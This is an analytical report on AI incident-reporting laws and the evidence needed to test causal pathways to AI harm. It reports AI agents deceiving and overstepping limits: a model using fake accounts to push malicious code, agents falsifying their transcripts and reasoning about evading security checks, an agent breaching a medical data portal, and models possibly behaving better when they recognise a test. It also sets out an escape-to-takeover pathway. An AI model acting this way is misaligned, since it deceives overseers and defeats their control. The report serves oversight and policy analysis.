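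Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agree that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of their training or the safeguards. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

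The reassurance therefore depends mostly on models lacking the means to cause harm, and it weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limit of its argument, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Better behaviour in tests would not establish a model's motive either. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models recognising that they are being tested. Either explanation would account for good behaviour in tests, but only the second implies that the models will behave worse when they believe nobody is testing them.

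The feared pathway runs well beyond anything in these records:

unauthorised access → hidden deployment → weakened monitoring → control of the developer → takeover

Incidents at today's level of capability are good tests of the starting point of a causal map. A single case can refute a claim that agents will not cooperate unless someone tells them to, or that they will stop once they recognise that an action is out of bounds. The July attack refuted both claims. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although many acknowledged that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

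The later arrows can be tested only in cases that reach those steps. No public case has reached control of a developer, so there are no successes or failures to compare at that point. When agents do fail, the failure may reflect only what they can do now. All 11 agents identified as the main coordinators of the July attack had stopped running by early 12 July, and the attack soon faded. This suggests that the operation was fragile, but it doesn't show that an operation run by more capable agents would be equally fragile.

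The causal map's arrow to a hidden deployment is also hard to test against incident records, because a deployment that stays hidden never enters them. No one can tell from a count of known incidents whether one in ten hidden deployments goes undiscovered or nine in ten.

Developers can test some of the later steps in exercises, for example by instructing agents to hide inside a copy of a company's network while a security team looks for them. This would measure means and opportunity but not motive, because the agents would be following instructions. Cotra's six-month forecast, which ends in late February 2027, is about what agents will be able to do, so such an exercise would be a fairer test of it than waiting for an incident.

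## What reporting laws collect, and which causal claims that would test

Outsiders could test explanations of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI chose to show them its agents' transcripts. Reporting laws could require developers to hand over such evidence. So far, these laws mostly require a report after serious harm, which helps governments notice disasters but provides little evidence for testing what caused them.

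### Which rules apply in December 2026

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, which began in 2025, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the developers of these models a year later, days after the Hugging Face attack became public.

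The other duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems such as hiring software. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably applies to few systems until then.

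The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 criteria but does not legally require anyone to report. The table compares it with the reporting laws, drawing on act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and the review by Sidhu and colleagues.

| Regime | Trigger | First report due | Questions about causes | Who receives it |
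|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violated rights; disrupted infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | Chain of events, root cause, failed safeguards | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, high-risk systems | Mostly the same harms | 2 to 15 days | What went wrong and the likely cause | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
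| California SB 53 | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Little beyond a short summary | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Little beyond a short summary | A new state technology office |
| OECD criteria | Actual harm | None | Direct or contributing cause; misuse, overreliance, human error; faults in data, model or system | Whoever adopts the criteria |

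The EU deadlines for general-purpose models come from a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to comply with the law. Companies that follow the code send a first report with the chain of events, an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Of the reporting requirements, the root cause analysis is the most useful for testing a causal map.

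New York requires all developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents. But its fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

The two states will publish only summaries of the reports, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. California can share the full reports with legislators and the governor, though those copies may omit what companies describe as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

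### The same attack in California and Europe

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked that definition against the Hugging Face attack. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires a model to have done all of the following:

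- used deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring;
- done so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour;
- demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the first two conditions, but the third was the hardest to satisfy. On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

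That was about two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings. They had found agents falsifying entries in their transcripts and reasoning about how to evade automated security checks. This makes the first condition easier to satisfy but doesn't settle whether the third is met. The best evidence on whether the attack was reportable came from an investigation that the reporting law did not require. Arnold and Llerena object to this order because a report is meant to produce the information that California expects a developer to have already.

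The EU's reporting duty does not depend on deception. It covers serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers of general-purpose AI*), so an attack that began in an internal test can count. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

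A researcher who compared official reports would therefore find the attack in Europe's records but not in those of California, where OpenAI is based. The difference comes entirely from the definitions. Even the European records seem incomplete. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November request for OpenAI and Anthropic to tell the Commission how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission probably would not have needed to ask for the number if it could work it out from the reports it already had.

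Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government was not told until September. A reporting deadline of 72 hours or 15 days would not necessarily have prevented that delay, because a deadline limits only the time between discovery and report. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe so, and OpenAI has often discovered its agents' misbehaviour months later. A report to Californian or EU authorities also would not necessarily reach the Australian government.

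### The fields that each arrow needs

Suppose an expert draws this pathway for an agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems:

safeguard off → agent leaves sandbox → agent enters another company's system → data stolen

To test the first arrow, an investigator needs to know how many runs had the safeguard on, how many had it off, and how many agents left the sandbox in each group. Testing the second requires records of agents that left the sandbox but got no further, and of what stopped them. For the third, the investigator needs records of break-ins in which nothing was stolen, and of what protections the other company had. Each comparison also requires the date of each step and the model version, since a new version may behave differently.

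| Field | EU, general-purpose models | California and New York | OECD criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, here the number of runs | No | No | Context of use, but not a count |
| Near misses | Only patterns linked to a reported incident | Only some deception | No |
| Comparable runs without harm | No | No | No |
| Safeguards active at the time | Those that failed or that someone got round | No | Partly, through questions about system faults |
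| Model version | The model involved | Not specifically | Less emphasis than on context |
| Dates | Start, end and chain of events | Date of the incident | Timeline |

Data from the EU template could refute a claim about the order of the steps, and a good root cause analysis could reveal a missing node. No regime collects enough to test the strength of any of the three arrows. The EU's near-miss field comes closest, but developers fill it in only when they report a serious incident, so a month of near misses without a serious incident would produce no report.

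The information on safeguards is also one-sided. Like the AI Incident Database, the EU template mostly records safeguards that failed, not those that worked.

California has another source that could help. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. A developer could include the number of runs and escapes, but the law requires only a summary. According to Counsel Stack, these summaries are also exempt from public records requests.

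### Why harmless cases matter more

Suppose developers carry out 100,000 runs in a year, and agents leave the sandbox in 500 of them. Forty of these agents enter another company's system, and two of those steal data. A law that covers only completed harm would produce two reports. In both, the agent left the sandbox, entered another system and stole data, so each step would seem to always lead to the next.

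Recording near misses corrects this. With the other 498 escapes on record, an investigator can calculate that 8% of escaped agents entered another system (40 of 500) and that 5% of those stole data (2 of 40). The investigator can also compare how often escapes led to break-ins with and without network monitoring, which the two completed thefts alone could not show. If 250 escapes happened with monitoring on and led to five break-ins, while the 250 without it led to 35, monitoring would seem to prevent most break-ins.

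Testing the first arrow also requires runs in which the agent stayed inside the sandbox, because the agent has already left it in every near miss. A developer needs to describe only a sample of the runs in which it stayed inside.

Take 20 escapes, 12 of them with the safeguard off. Whether 12 is a lot depends on how often the safeguard is off in ordinary runs. Suppose it was off in four of 20 comparable runs where the agent stayed inside. The odds ratio is

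(12 / 8) ÷ (4 / 16) = 6.

Because escapes are rare, this means that an agent is about six times as likely to get out with the safeguard off. With so few records, the 95% confidence interval is wide, and more records of different kinds narrow it by different amounts:

| Escapes | Runs without an escape | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Cannot be calculated | None |
| 20 | 20 | 6 | 1.5 to 25 |
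| 200 | 20 | 6 | 1.9 to 19 |
| 20 | 200 | 6 | 2.3 to 16 |

Adding 180 harmless runs would narrow the interval more than adding 180 escapes. With only 20 harmless runs for comparison, the interval would still be about 2 to 18 even with an unlimited number of escapes. The developer's logs already contain harmless runs, whereas more escapes would be undesirable.

The harmless runs must be comparable to the harmful ones. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block risky hacking requests to measure how well its models could hack. Comparing those runs with ordinary office tasks would mix up the effect of switching off the classifiers with the effect of asking an agent to hack. A fair comparison would use other runs of the same test, some with the classifiers on.

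### What aviation can and cannot teach

A crash showed the aviation industry the value of reporting near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

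The near miss was valuable evidence about the cause. When two crews from different airlines make the same mistake after the same kind of instruction, the instruction is a more likely cause than one pilot's carelessness. Flights that received that kind of instruction and stayed high enough could have shown what prevented the mistake.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety incidents confidentially to NASA. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly. Voluntary reports can't show how common a mistake is, but aviation also has flight counts, onboard recorders and independent accident investigators.

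This is harder to copy for AI. Airliners of one type fly for decades, but developers replace their models within months, so a near miss with last year's model may reveal little about this year's. Investigators can measure how close two aircraft came, but nobody has agreed how close an agent must come to causing harm before it counts as a near miss. Agent runs are also harder to compare than flights, because some last a minute and others several days.

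A developer may not notice an agent's escape, whereas a pilot usually knows about a near miss. Unlike a flight recorder, the agent may also have altered the records. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning gives models incentives to mislead investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise the problem.

Removing names also protects an AI company less than it protects an airline pilot. With so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described.

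### Proposals for wider reporting and independent investigation

Broader reporting and record-keeping rules could supply the missing fields. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants governments to specify which data developers must keep. Without that requirement, an investigator may know which comparison to make but find that the developer no longer has the logs.

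GovAI has called for better ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would help test the later arrows in a causal map. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. Until someone connected the attack to those agents, Hugging Face had a record of the harm but not of its origin, and OpenAI had the agents' logs.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the events most likely to change a government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure, rather than on deaths or damage. They also want regulators to have the power to set detailed requirements and investigate. New York could act without passing another law, because the state's new office may consider additional reporting requirements, including information gathered after an incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law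 Section 1429*).

Matias and Zhang point out that reports from frontier developers would miss many harms from models that people download and run themselves. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread between devices. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone in the supply chain, and rules based on a system's autonomy, tools and setting as well as the computing power used to train it.

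Even with wider reporting, developers would still be explaining their own failures. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU does not require. The terms of an investigation also limit which causal claims it can test. In the voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not how the safeguards affected the attack.

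An investigator with legal powers could insist on studying that arrow. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by third parties. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack. Annual audits alone would not have explained the attack, but auditors might have noticed beforehand that agents were leaving one another messages in a shared software store.

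### Burden, secrecy and the incentive to look away

Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting would mean more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. At worst, many trivial alerts could hide a serious one. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular summaries for most events and rapid notice only for those that need a rapid response. Regular summaries suit causal testing well, because near misses and harmless runs are most useful as counts. A quarterly table of runs and escapes, divided by model version and safeguard, would take less time to read than hundreds of narratives.

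Companies also have legitimate secrets, and a detailed description of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Confidential reports to a competent regulator would solve much of this problem, but anonymous totals for the public can hide how often two features occurred in the same incident, which a causal test needs. Suppose New York's annual summary lists 40 incidents, 20 with a safeguard off and 20 in which an agent stole data. Those could be the same 20 incidents or two separate sets of 20. The state could publish how many incidents had both features, only one or neither, without naming a company. If the numbers were small enough to identify a developer, it could combine several years.

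Privacy is a harder problem when agents work for the public. Sidhu and colleagues note that logs can expose users, and that attackers can sometimes recover identities from data a company has tried to anonymise. Counts of runs, versions and safeguards don't require the text of anyone's conversations, and many of developers' own test runs involve no member of the public. But tracing a chatbot's advice to a later injury requires personal data, so wider reporting would help less in testing that pathway.

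The biggest threat to the evidence is that companies may learn to report less, or to avoid finding anything they would have to report. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some of them a reason to avoid reporting. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem, in which a company that must disclose what its risk assessments find can do fewer or weaker ones. They propose minimum standards for the assessments. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The EU already specifies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

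A safe harbour could also protect a negligent company, so its terms would have to exclude recklessness and concealment. The number of reports alone would not show whether it worked, since a rise could mean more candour or more incidents. Regulators could instead look at incidents discovered by victims, journalists and researchers, and check what share developers had already reported. If outsiders discovered 20 in a year and developers had reported 15 of them first, the estimated reporting rate for such incidents would be 75%. A fall to 25% after a large fine would suggest that the fine had discouraged companies from reporting. This check would miss incidents confined to a company's own systems, and regulators would need access to the company's logs to find those.
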